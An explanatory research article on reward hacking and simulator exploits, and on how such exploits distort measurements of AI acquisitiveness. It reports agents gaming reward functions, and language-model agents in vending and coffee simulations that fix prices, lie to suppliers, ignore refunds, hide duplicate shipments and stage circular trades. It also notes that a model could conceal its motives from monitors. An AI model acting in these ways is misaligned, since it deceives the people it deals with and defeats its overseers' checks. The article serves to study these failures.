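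Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, report a clearer fault in the same game. The game takes a key the character is carrying and awards points for it, but the key then reappears. The loop can repeat indefinitely, yielding unlimited points.

Their exploration method runs many copies of the game with random actions. When the character in one copy dies, that copy restarts from the state of the surviving copy with the most accumulated reward, and from time to time all copies do so. A copy that entered the key loop by chance would therefore keep its lead, and the others would restart from inside the loop. They train a policy only afterwards, to reproduce what the search has found. Random actions and a rule for selecting the highest-scoring copy would be enough to accumulate points here, without any learned tendency to accumulate.

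*First return, then explore* (2020) describes a bug that traps agents in the treasure room at the end of a level in Montezuma's Revenge. In the software that runs the game for researchers, an agent on its last life cannot move on to the next level. Trained agents often reached the room on their last life because losing a life carried no penalty, and they had learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards. The researchers therefore ended each episode at the first death. Some lists of exploits include a third case from the game, in which an agent collects endless treasure in this room. They credit it to the earlier paper, *Go-Explore* (2019), which introduced another method that explores by returning to earlier states. The bug described in the follow-up paper does not by itself supply treasure, so the endless-treasure claim needs separate evidence.

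A Minecraft agent learned to earn reward for an item it had not crafted. OpenAI researchers first trained the agent to imitate videos of human players, then rewarded it for obtaining items on the way to harder goals. Dharna and colleagues recount that a player can click an item in the recipe book and close the inventory before the crafting grid fills. The item then appears in the inventory, although the player has not crafted it or used any materials. It is useless, but the reward function counted it. The agent learned to do this with the crafting table, so it never had the real table it needed to make a pickaxe.

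The trick did not appear when the researchers started from a model that had imitated only the first minutes of human games. They suggest that this model had a firmer grasp of basic crafting and so went on to tools that earned more reward. Whether the agent exploited the fault thus depended on what it had learned beforehand. In a study of accumulation, a count of the items displayed in the inventory would have included wealth that the agent could not use.

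### Points without limit

In Q\*bert, another Atari game, the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies. *Back to Basics* (2018) reports that agents evolved by researchers at the University of Freiburg exploited two faults in the game. To exploit one, the agent lured an enemy into jumping off the edge after it and scored points for the kill. The game did not count the agent's own fall as a lost life, so the agent could repeat this until the episode reached its limit of 100,000 frames.

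The other bug was previously unknown. After the agent completed the first level in a particular sequence, the game did not advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the agent kept collecting points while hopping around, seemingly at random. Lehman and colleagues report that this raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million, although the game's counter only goes up to 99,999 and rolled over many times. The developers of the original Q\*bert, who had made a different version, had not known of the bug either.

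The exploit did not work every time, and the same network scored low in 22 of 30 evaluation runs. The highest average listed for the method is 263,242, with a spread of 433,050. A mixture of very high and low scores would produce figures like these. For example, if eight runs scored 950,000 and 22 scored 12,000, the average would be about 262,000, though no run would have scored close to that.

A counter that rolls over can also hide an agent's success. In Montezuma's Revenge, the score resets once it passes a million, and the research software recorded this as a reward of minus one million. According to *First return, then explore*, no earlier agent had scored high enough to trigger the bug. After the researchers patched it, their agents beat the human record of 1.2 million.

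In the boat race CoastRunners, an agent exploited the scoring rules rather than a glitch. Players score by hitting targets, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe how the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It scored on average 20% higher than human players without finishing the race, even though it caught fire and crashed into other boats. Clark and Amodei suggest learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback or training on many similar games, but report no test of these remedies.

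Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues trained teams of agents in StarCraft II, rewarding them for each point of damage to an enemy's health or shields. The shields of one type of enemy, the Protoss, grow back. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that agents stopped short of killing these enemies, let the shields recover and damaged them again. Destroying an enemy with H points of health and S points of shields earns H + S if the shields never regrow, and H + (k + 1)S if they first regrow fully k times. Only the length of the episode limits this reward. Subtracting a point of reward for each shield point that grows back would cancel the gain. Dharna and colleagues mention a patch but don't describe what it changed.

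The aim of the game NetHack is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that researchers usually train them on the game's score, which also rises when they kill monsters, collect gold or go deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters. The game's rules allowed this, and the natural remedy would be a better reward.

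A reward for curiosity can also be inexhaustible. Peter Whidden trained an agent on Pokémon Red and rewarded it for seeing screens unlike those it had already seen. The agent stayed in a corner of the first town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new combinations. After watching where it got stuck, Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the agent moved on.

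### Repairs that uncovered further exploits

A single patch often does not end the problem. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with movable boxes, walls and ramps. At first the playing area had no edge, and the hiders, who got a head start, picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and penalized agents for leaving it.

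Hiders then learned to block doorways with boxes, and seekers learned to climb over walls using ramps, as the researchers had hoped. But the agents also found other weaknesses in the simulated physics. An agent could apply a force to itself whether or not it stood on the ground, so seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" them to the hiders' shelter. Hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that forced them through the outer wall, out of the seekers' reach. A ledger of the ramps inside the playing area would have shown their removal as an undeclared loss.

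Lehman and colleagues describe an even longer series of repairs to an experiment by Charles Ofria of Michigan State University, who studied digital organisms, self-copying programs that ran faster if they performed certain tasks. To stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, he tested each mutant in isolation and removed those that copied faster than their parents. Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose again, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test's unchanging inputs and stop copying there. After Ofria made the inputs random, organisms performed the tasks only some of the time, so that some passed the test and copied faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent during the run.

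William Punch and a group of physicists used a program to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next search broke a different physical law, and the collaborators abandoned the project.

Dharna and colleagues give the StarCraft II agents as another example. They write that after researchers patched the shield exploit, agents learned to hand their battles over to the game's built-in AI. But Jakob Foerster, who supplied the account of agents using the built-in AI, says this happened in "the first experiments", which did not use the reward for damage, so it is doubtful that the patch came first.

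The hide-and-seek and copying cases show that continued training or selection can find other exploits after one is removed. They don't show that exploits are endless, and Sims's creatures and Ofria's organisms both stopped exploiting the simulator in the reported ways after enough repairs.

### Lower taxes within the rules

The closest evidence from a trading economy is the tax planning in Gather-Trade-Build, where high earners shifted income between tax years. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect by comparing each agent's tax with what it would have owed on the same total income spread evenly over the years. Agents paid less than that under some tax schedules, but not under one modelled on US federal income tax.

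Bunching income into fewer years lowers an agent's total tax only where the rate falls as income rises. Suppose the tax is 50% on the first 100 coins a year and 10% on anything above. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, while one that earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second pays 50 + 10 = 60. If the two rates are swapped, the steady earner pays 20 and the uneven one 60. Rates in the federal schedule rise throughout, but the schedule that Zheng and colleagues' tax-setting network learned had, on average, its highest rates for incomes between 39 and 160 coins and much lower rates just above.

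The economy shares out all tax revenue equally, so with four agents, the 40 coins saved in tax in the example reduce each agent's share by 10. The agent that planned its taxes gains 30 coins and the other three lose 10 each, so the total does not change. The rules allow this strategy, so there is no bug to fix, and a researcher who dislikes the result would have to change the tax schedule.

### What the agents could keep

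The table sorts the cases by what the agent obtained.

| Case | What the agent obtained | Could it hold or spend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimmers, Cheney's soft robots | Energy | No, it went straight into movement |
| PolyWorld, as retold | Food energy | Yes |
| Montezuma's Revenge, reappearing key | A second key | Yes |
| Montezuma's Revenge, key loop | A key, exchanged for points | The key, until the game took it |
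| Minecraft | An item shown in the inventory | It could hold the item but not use it |
| Q\*bert, CoastRunners, StarCraft II shields, NetHack camping | Points or reward | No |
| Gather-Trade-Build, tax planning | Coins that would have gone in tax | Yes, but no new coins appeared |

The tax planning did not exploit a fault. Of the other cases, only the two from Montezuma's Revenge involve a usable resource and were reported by the researchers who studied them, and the reappearing key may not have been a fault either. The agents also had nobody to sell a key to. The documented cases therefore support the claim that learning can find a profitable fault, but a trained agent duplicating goods in a market remains an extrapolation from them. These accounts also don't describe tests of whether an agent that had profited from a fault went on to gather more than it needed elsewhere.

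### How common such exploits are

Dharna and colleagues write that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning "routinely uncover exploits and loopholes in reward functions". Krakovna and colleagues called such behaviour common in 2020, when they had about 60 examples. A list of examples cannot establish either claim, though both may be true.

*AI Finds A Way*, the collection by Dharna and colleagues, contains 26 anecdotes, but they do not show how often agents find exploits. If they came from 100 environments, the rate would be 26%, and if they came from 10,000, it would be 0.26%. Some of the 26 do not involve exploits, since the collection also covers brilliant moves in Go and discoveries in physics. Calculating a rate would require an audit that also counts the environments in which researchers trained agents, looked for exploits and found none.

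Striking cases were more likely to reach print. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers with nothing odd to report had no reason to respond. The collections are also not independent. Joel Lehman, Victoria Krakovna and Jeff Clune all helped to write *AI Finds A Way*, and CoastRunners appears both there and in Krakovna's earlier article.

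Other biases lead the collections to understate how often exploits occur. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers tend to treat exploits as obstacles, fix the bug and publish only the repaired experiment. Exploits that nobody notices are never reported. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than the collections suggest.

Accounts of the same exploit can also differ. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward given to the agent, whereas OpenAI described them in its own post as the game's ordinary score. This changes whether the researchers' mistake was adding a bad reward or trusting an existing one. Of the 26 anecdotes in *AI Finds A Way*, 16 are newly documented accounts from the scientists involved. Such accounts preserve cases that would otherwise be lost, but they seldom include the logs or repeated runs others would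 need to check them.

The collections include cases where different methods arrived at the same trick, which makes it unlikely that exploits are a quirk of one algorithm. An evolutionary algorithm produced a six-legged robot that walked on its elbows when the task required that its feet never touch the ground. Years later, a reinforcement-learning algorithm produced a humanoid that slid along on its hips with its feet in the air.

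Whether an agent finds a fault also depends on how well it explores. One NetHack task asks agents to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down. Martin Klissarov and colleagues added a reward based on a language model's judgement of progress, and their agents succeeded in 40% of attempts. The recorded games showed that the agents had stayed on the first level, where they killed and ate a yellow mold. This made the character hallucinate, so monsters changed appearance at random, and when a monster next to the character happened to look like the Oracle, the environment recorded a success. Agents trained on the same task with earlier algorithms had not found this exploit. An environment with no known exploits may therefore still contain some that a more capable agent would find.

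## Language-model agents in business and market simulations

A language model that runs a simulated business starts with knowledge that an agent trained from scratch lacks. An agent acting at random had to find the sawmill loop by chance, but a language model could work it out from the price list and use it on its first day. It could therefore exploit a fault in an economy where it has never trained.

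Designers usually give a language model its task in a written prompt. If they ask it to make as much money as possible, a model that accumulates money is following its instructions. Researchers explaining the result therefore need to consider the prompt, as well as a possible simulator fault or a learned tendency to accumulate money.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If a model calls a price a bug and then trades on it, the text is evidence that it exploited the bug knowingly, which its final balance could not show. But the text can also mislead. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that has language models run real and simulated shops, warns in its *Safety Report* (2025) that a more capable model might realise that people monitor its written output and leave out its real motives.

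### A year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

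The prompt tells the model to maximize its profits and bank balance, and specifies that only the balance at the end of the year counts. A model that did nothing would be unable to pay the fee after 250 days, and the simulation would end its run after more than ten days without payment. The model must therefore earn money to last the year. Because the prompt asks for as much money as possible, no balance could exceed what the task calls for, and the score therefore does not measure acquisitiveness.

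A bank balance has no maximum, so a fault could raise it without limit. In September 2026, Andon Labs ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first, with an average of $15,514.70 over five runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports the benchmark makers' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, about four times GPT-6 Astra's average. The sawmill loop, which multiplied the stake by 1.6 on each trip, would have turned $500 into about $88,000 in eleven trips. The averages therefore show no sign of an unlimited source of money, although a fault worth a few dollars a day could go unnoticed in them.

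The sales formula could allow unlimited income if it guaranteed at least one sale a day at any price. A model that charged $10,000 for a can of cola would then earn at least $10,000 a day. This example is hypothetical, and nothing suggests that the real formula works this way. Suppliers are another possible weakness, because a model might persuade one to give goods away. Free stock would lower the model's costs, but its income would still depend on how much its customers bought.

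### Claude Opus 5 and its rivals

Vending-Bench Arena puts several models in charge of vending machines at the same location. They can email, pay and trade with one another, but each has its own score. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives $11,182 as Opus 5's result in the competition, but Andon Labs lists that figure as the model's average when it ran a machine alone.

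TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices with competitors and broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements. A cartel can raise what customers pay, and a broken truce can take sales from a rival, but neither creates money from nothing.

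Opus 5 also deceived suppliers by inventing offers from their competitors. If a supplier lowers its price in response, the model keeps money that the supplier would otherwise have received, and the total amount of money again stays the same.

Opus 5's treatment of refunds came closest to exploiting a flaw in the environment. According to TechRepublic, it refunded customers only $8.54 over six runs, whereas the winner, GPT-5.6 Sol, refunded $655. During one of these runs, Opus 5 decided to ignore refund emails because it saw no clear penalty for doing so. If the designers meant businesses to suffer for neglecting customers, the simulation lacked an intended penalty. The gain was small, however, since GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds averaged about $109 a run, or 1.5% of its final balance. The simulation also imposed no penalty when a model reported a rival to management, because every such email received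 the same automatic reply.

Some conduct in later runs is harder to classify. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts. In another run, it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda that actually cost it $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

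These are ordinary, if dishonest, ways to bargain. But GPT-6 Sol also kept goods its suppliers had never charged it for, and xAI's Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs deliberately made suppliers unreliable, so these mistakes may be part of the test. If the program delivered the same order twice by accident, however, that would be a duplication bug like those in New World. Researchers could use a ledger to tell the two apart only if the designers had declared in advance which supplier errors they intended. In either case, a model that hides an extra shipment is deceiving the supplier.

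### Store credit at fifty to one

The clearest case of runaway wealth in this group occurred in a real shop, where people exploited a language model. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with language models making the business decisions. Employees at those companies often tried to fool the models.

One agent, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, offered a "happy hour" price of $1 for almost anything. When a customer asked to buy store credit, the agent sold him $50 of it for $1. A second customer then arranged to buy $50,000 of credit for $1,000. The agent let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit itself, and after another $13 of orders it recorded a remaining balance of $48,987.

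This has the form of a conversion loop. If each dollar of credit buys $50 of new credit, a customer who keeps reinvesting can turn $1 into $312.5 million in five rounds. The credit soon exceeded what the shop could honour, since its account held only about $1,001. After another customer questioned whether the happy hour was viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

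The language model, not a programming error, set the price. A simulated economy with language models as suppliers could fail in the same way if an agent found a supplier that it could persuade to give goods away. To prevent this, the program itself would have to enforce limits, such as a minimum price for each good or a finite stock for each supplier.

### Revenue from coffee that goes nowhere

Accounts can also grow without any new goods or money. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee supply chain with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. A language model runs each of the six firms, which start with $7,000 in cash and trade for 90 simulated days. The model under test runs one roaster from an isolated computer. It can affect the economy only through a fixed set of commands, and the environment calculates its income from a separate ledger.

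In the main experiment, the prompt tells each model to maximize net income, which is roughly revenue minus costs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, with an average of $15,925 over three runs, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $14,369. The gap is smaller than the standard deviation of Sonnet's runs, which was $3,541. GPT-6 Astra had more revenue than Sonnet, $45,778 against $35,560, so a ranking by revenue would have put it first. Three of the eight models earned less than a simple rule-based program.

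Sugiura and colleagues then gave both roasters the same revenue target and tried different models as the rival. GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so both could record revenue. Sonnet 5.5 refused every proposal, but other rivals often accepted. Whether the accounts were inflated therefore depended on both models.

Suppose roaster A sells coffee that cost it $1,000 to roaster B for $5,000, then buys it back for the same price. The two payments cancel out and A has its coffee again, but each firm has recorded $5,000 of revenue. A has also recorded a $4,000 profit, because it now lists the coffee's cost as $5,000. The firms do not need the cash at first, since the rules let them agree to pay up to 90 days later. They can repeat the exchange, adding $5,000 to each firm's revenue each time.

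CoffeeBench has a rule that removes most of the profit from such trades. At the end of the run, the environment reduces the recorded value of unsold stock to the recent market price if that is lower than its cost. It takes the price of roasted coffee from sales to retailers and ignores trades between firms that have sold to each other. If the market price of A's coffee is $1,500, its recorded value falls from $5,000 to $1,500. The profit falls from $4,000 to $500, because the coffee was originally recorded at $1,000. The revenue stays at $5,000, so the rule doesn't stop a firm that only wants to meet a revenue target.

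Neither firm creates coffee or cash, so a ledger of both would balance throughout. Revenue can grow without limit, but the firms cannot spend it, much like the points that agents collected in Q\*bert. The revenue target is enough to explain the inflated revenue, so there is no need to assume a general desire for wealth.

### A factory with no natural limit

In the computer game Factorio, players mine raw materials and build automated factories. In *Factorio Learning Environment*, Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025) tested six language models in this game. In the open-ended version, they gave each model unlimited space and resources and told it to build the largest factory it could. Abundant ore is part of the design, so a huge output would not by itself indicate a fault.

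The main score is based on the value of everything the factory produces. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that this score "is affected by exploitation", so they also count milestones, such as making a new kind of item for the first time. The gap between two models can look very different on the two measures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's median production score was 293,206, more than five times the 54,998 of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, but it reached only 28 milestones to Llama's 26.

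The experiment was a weak test of whether the environment had exploitable faults. Hopkins and colleagues did not train the models in the game, and each model had eight runs of up to 5,000 steps. Even the best models struggled to coordinate more than six machines when an item had over three ingredients. Agents this limited might not exploit a fault because they cannot find it or cannot carry out the necessary steps.

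### Closing loopholes after every round of training

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a language model and, during training, patched the loopholes it found. Their 72 environments are written systems of rules, in areas such as finance and healthcare, that reward a measured outcome. Of these, 32 come from real regulations whose loopholes governments or other institutions later closed. The researchers removed the corrections to see whether the model would find the loopholes again. Another 20 contain invented loopholes, and the last 20 move those loopholes into fictional worlds.

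The trained model reads the rules, the scoring criteria and a list of patches, then writes a plan. A second language model translates the plan into actions, works out their effects and scores the result. The trained model has no access to the list of possible actions or the rules that determine their effects.

After each round, the system writes a patch for every loophole the model has exploited and adds it to the prompt. A plan that violates a patch earns no reward. Any other valid plan earns 0.5, or 1 if its score beats the best so far, plus up to 1 more depending on how it ranks against other plans from the same round. The reward is therefore highest for a plan that sets a new record without using a patched loophole.

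In the environments based on real regulations, the trained model rediscovered on average 61.25% of the known loopholes, and 90.85% of the strategies it found matched a known loophole. Liu and colleagues also sampled the same number of plans from the untrained model, without showing it any patches, and these covered 53.75% of the known loopholes. Training therefore added 7.5 percentage points. Prior knowledge may explain much of the untrained model's coverage, because the researchers took the loopholes from news reports, forums and policy documents that the model could have seen before.

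This objection applies less to the invented environments, where about a third of the trained model's distinct strategies matched none of the planted loopholes, compared with 12.8% in the historical environments. Liu and colleagues treat the unmatched strategies as new discoveries, though a missing match could also be an error by the model that judged the matches.

Liu and colleagues report that patches often closed only shallow versions of a loophole, and that the model then found subtler ones as training continued. Agents in the hide-and-seek experiment also found new exploits after each repair. But here the reward explicitly favoured plans that beat the previous record, so one would expect the search for loopholes to continue even if the model had no lasting tendency to exploit them.

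A language model calculates the outcomes, so the trained model might have learned to exploit the simulator's biases instead of gaps in the rules. Liu and colleagues tested for this by asking the trained model which of two plans the simulator would score higher, and it could not reliably tell. Human reviewers accepted 89.8% of a sample of the simulator's judgments about which actions a plan contained. The exploits therefore appear to rely on the written rules, although the simulator still makes some errors. They raise a score under those rules without giving the model goods or money it could keep.

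### Instructions and learned dispositions

Of these cases, only the one involving store credit came close to unlimited wealth, and the language model gave the credit away. The vending and coffee results show models using underhanded tactics when instructed to maximize a balance or reach a target. An obedient model with few scruples could behave this way without any tendency to accumulate wealth for its own sake.

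Models behave differently under much the same instructions, which suggests that training affects how willing they are to collude or deceive. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 formed fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models and also earned less. The next month, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported a return to deception and power-seeking in Claude Fable 5, which planned to dictate a competitor's prices by making him depend on it for supplies. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its competitive games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. Part of the difference may come from the rivals, which changed between rounds.

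A model's conduct in one simulation may also not predict its conduct in another very well. According to Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra never lied in the vending simulation, where it had the highest average balance, but it proposed the circular trades in CoffeeBench when it had a revenue target. Similarly, Anthropic describes Opus 5 as its most aligned model yet on an automated behaviour audit, despite the cartels in the vending competition. These results fit a willingness to break rules in particular circumstances better than a general drive for resources.

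The real vending machines offer some evidence against such a drive. Andon Labs writes that its agents tried to expand into new markets and win more customers, but never sought more power than the business could use. They did not resist maintenance or shutdown. They also regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and none made a meaningful profit. The models date from 2025 or earlier and worked under close human supervision, so more capable models with less oversight might behave differently.

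## How an exploit passes for acquisitiveness in the measurements

To test whether an agent has a general drive for resources, researchers could measure what it owns at the end of a run, how fast its wealth grows, how much it holds beyond what its task needs, what share of the economy it owns, or how many different goals it could achieve from its position. A fault in the simulator can distort all of these measures.

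The distortions are easy to calculate in a made-up economy. Four agents trade in a market, and each needs 30 coins at the end of the run to pay a fee. If the market works properly, each agent has 40 coins when the fee is due. In the faulty version, an agent receives 10 coins for each empty order, and a purse can hold at most 1,000 coins.

### Final holdings and growth

An agent with 40 coins fills its purse by placing 96 empty orders. If the programmers had set the limit at 10,000 coins, the same policy would end up with ten times as many coins in a long enough run. Its final holdings therefore depend on the purse limit, the size of the payout and the length of the run. Honest income also depends on the simulator's settings, but the agent has to give up something to earn it. The labour it accepts for coins it does not need suggests how strongly it prefers having them. The agent gives up almost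 nothing to place an empty order, so even the faintest preference for coins would be enough to explain why it does so.

Growth rates can make an agent's interest in money appear to change when it hasn't. The first empty order takes the agent from 40 to 50 coins, a gain of 25%, while the last takes it from 990 to 1,000, a gain of 1%, so the agent seems to lose interest in money as it gets richer. An agent that reinvests everything in the sawmill loop gains 60% on every trip, so its interest seems constant. Both agents use a fault whenever they can, but their growth rates differ because the first fault adds 10 coins each time and the second multiplies the stake.

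Averaging over training runs can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the agent in each of ten runs finds the fault at a different time and jumps from 40 to 1,000 coins when it does. The average rises by 96 coins with each discovery, which could look like a tendency that strengthens gradually during training, even though the change in each run was sudden.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of sudden switch in Wordle. Language models played ten games in a row with full memory of the earlier ones, and the answer was in a file hidden among those they could read. The models often needed several games to find the file, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. In a market, the same pattern would produce ordinary earnings until the discovery and a steep climb afterwards.

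### Holdings beyond the task's need

Subtracting the 30 coins that the task needs gives an agent's surplus, which is 10 coins for the honest agents in the example and 970 for an agent with a full purse. But a large surplus can arise by accident. If the fault paid 500 coins at a time, an agent that started with an empty purse, used the fault once and then stopped would have a surplus of 470 coins.

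A surplus can also result from indifference. Suppose the reward depends only on paying the fee, and placing orders is free. A policy that stops at 30 coins then earns the same reward as one that continues to 1,000, so the reward favours neither. Which one emerges may depend on the network's random initial weights.

If the reward keeps rising with wealth, the bug changes how much wealth is worth having, as the hypothetical market error in Gather-Trade-Build did. Researchers who calculated the agent's need from the intended prices would count everything above about 880 coins as surplus, even though every extra coin still increased the agent's reward.

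### Share of all resources

A researcher might prefer to measure an agent's share of the economy, since controlling most of the resources sounds closer to power than having many coins does. In the example, each agent owns 25% of the 160 coins when none exploits the fault. If one agent uses the fault to fill its purse, the total rises to 1,120 coins and that agent's share rises to 89%.

To reach 89% without creating money, the agent would have to take coins from the others until they had fewer than six each. If it exploits the fault instead, they still have 40 each and can all pay the fee. The agent's share is the same in both cases, but it takes coins from the others only in the first. Exploiting the fault could still harm them indirectly, because their 40 coins will buy less if goods are scarce and sellers raise prices as money becomes plentiful.

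If every agent exploits the fault, the measure fails in the opposite way, by missing the exploit. Each agent then has 1,000 coins and a 25% share, the same share as in the honest economy. This is likely when all the agents run copies of the same policy, because a trick that one learns becomes available to all. Measures of inequality would also miss the exploit, because they would show perfect equality.

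### Option value

Option value avoids counting coins altogether. It is the average value an agent could attain over many possible goals, so it rises with anything that is useful for many purposes. Turner and colleagues give it a precise form, which they call POWER. For a state s and a discount factor γ,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a goal, written as a reward for each state, and V\* is the largest total discounted reward an agent with that goal could collect starting from s. E is the average over all the goals under consideration. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent had no control over where it started. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

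In a simple example, ten goods cost 10, 20 and so on up to 100 coins. Each of ten equally likely goals gives one point of reward per step for owning a different good. An agent with 30 coins and no income can buy any one of the three cheapest goods, so it can achieve three of the ten goals, and the formula gives a POWER of 0.3.

If the agent can also use a loop that yields 10 coins per step, every good comes within reach. The good priced at 40 coins takes one extra step, which reduces its value by a factor of γ, and the one priced at 100 takes seven. The result is

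POWER = (3 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁷) / 10

This is 0.97 with γ at 0.99 and 0.77 with γ at 0.9. In both cases, the option value more than doubles before the agent gathers any coins.

The increase also doesn't depend on the agent's inclinations, because POWER is a property of a state and is calculated as if any agent in that state would pursue each goal as well as possible. The score is the same whether an agent has never noticed the loop or uses it constantly.

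To measure behaviour using option value, researchers would have to check whether the agent moves towards states where it is higher. Turner and colleagues define power-seeking actions in roughly this way, by comparing the POWER of the states to which different actions lead. A loop that is available everywhere shrinks the differences in POWER between states. Without the loop, earning 10 more coins raises an agent's POWER from 0.3 to 0.4, but with the loop and γ at 0.99, the same 10 coins add only about 0.007. An agent that gathered coins compulsively would then hardly seem to seek power. If the loop works in only one place, such as a sawmill, an agent that walks there to make planks for a house will seem to be seeking a great deal of power.

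The result also depends on the choice of goals. If all ten goals were for goods that cost 30 coins or less, the agent could achieve every one at the start, and the loop would add nothing. Turner and colleagues give an extreme example in which every goal rewards only being shut down, so being shut down has the highest POWER.

In a realistic economy, nobody can calculate the best policy for every goal. Researchers would probably train a separate agent for each goal and average the results, so the estimate could jump if one of them happened to find the fault.

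### Comparing two training conditions

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing agents that differ only in how they were trained. A fault in the agents' shared economy cancels out of the comparison only if they are all equally likely to exploit it.

Suppose researchers want to know whether caring about the distant future makes agents accumulate more. They train one group with a short horizon (a low discount factor) and another with a long horizon (a high discount factor). Without the fault, the short-horizon agents would end with 40 coins and the long-horizon agents with 46. With the fault, agents find the exploit in 5% of the short-horizon runs and 60% of the long-horizon runs, and end those runs with 1,000 coins. The short-horizon mean becomes 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 88 and the long-horizon mean becomes 0.4 × 46 + 0.6 × 1,000 ≈ 618, so the measured difference between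 the groups rises from 6 coins to about 530.

Discovery rates could plausibly differ because the discount factor affects the appeal of both the exploit and saving. In the sawmill example, the loop was worth more than building houses only when γ exceeded about 0.8. Of the 530 coins, about 525 come from the difference in how often the runs exploit the fault, and fewer than 6 from the difference in saving without the exploit.

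Other ways of summarising the runs give different numbers but don't solve the problem. The geometric mean in the table gives extreme values less weight than the ordinary mean does.

| Summary of final holdings | Short horizon | Long horizon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean without the fault | 40 | 46 | 6 |
| Mean with the fault | 88 | 618 | 530 |
| Median with the fault | 40 | 1,000 | 960 |
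| Geometric mean with the fault | 47 | 292 | 245 |

The median is the least reliable measure here because more than half of the long-horizon runs exploit the fault. If only 40% did, the median would not show the exploit at all.

A standard significance test would not reveal the problem either. If 1 of 20 runs exploits the fault in one group and 12 of 20 do in the other, the difference of 530 coins is more than four times its standard error, and adding more runs would make the researchers more certain of the wrong explanation.

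Evidence from office-style computer tasks, which involved no trading, suggests that training can change how often agents exploit an environment. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 language models on tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs, each with an honest solution and tempting shortcuts. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share an architecture and initial training, but their developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Thaman cautions that the rest of their later training also differed, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause.

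Even rates as low as these would matter in a simulated economy. If every run with an exploit ended with 1,000 coins and every honest run ended with 40, models with these two rates would average about 46 and 173 coins, even though they saved the same amount in honest runs.

Thaman also found that shortcuts generally became more common as tasks got longer. This fits the two-horizon example less closely than it seems to, because task length differs from the agent's training horizon. Most of the increase came at the fifth step of a chain, which was also the first step whose result the models could not check. They may have taken the shortcut because the result was hard to check, rather than because the task was long.

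### Dropping the runs that exploited

Leaving out the runs that used the exploit corrects the measurements if those runs would otherwise have resembled the rest. They may not have, because the agents that find a market fault may well be those that trade the most, and heavy traders may also save more or less than others.

Suppose that, without the fault, half of the long-horizon runs would have ended with 60 coins and half with 32, for the same average of 46 as before. If the runs that would have ended with 60 coins find the exploit first, the 60% of long-horizon runs that exploit it include all of them and a few of the others. The remaining long-horizon runs average 32 coins, against 40 for the short-horizon runs. Researchers would therefore measure a difference of −8 coins instead of the true +6, and conclude that a long horizon makes agents save less.

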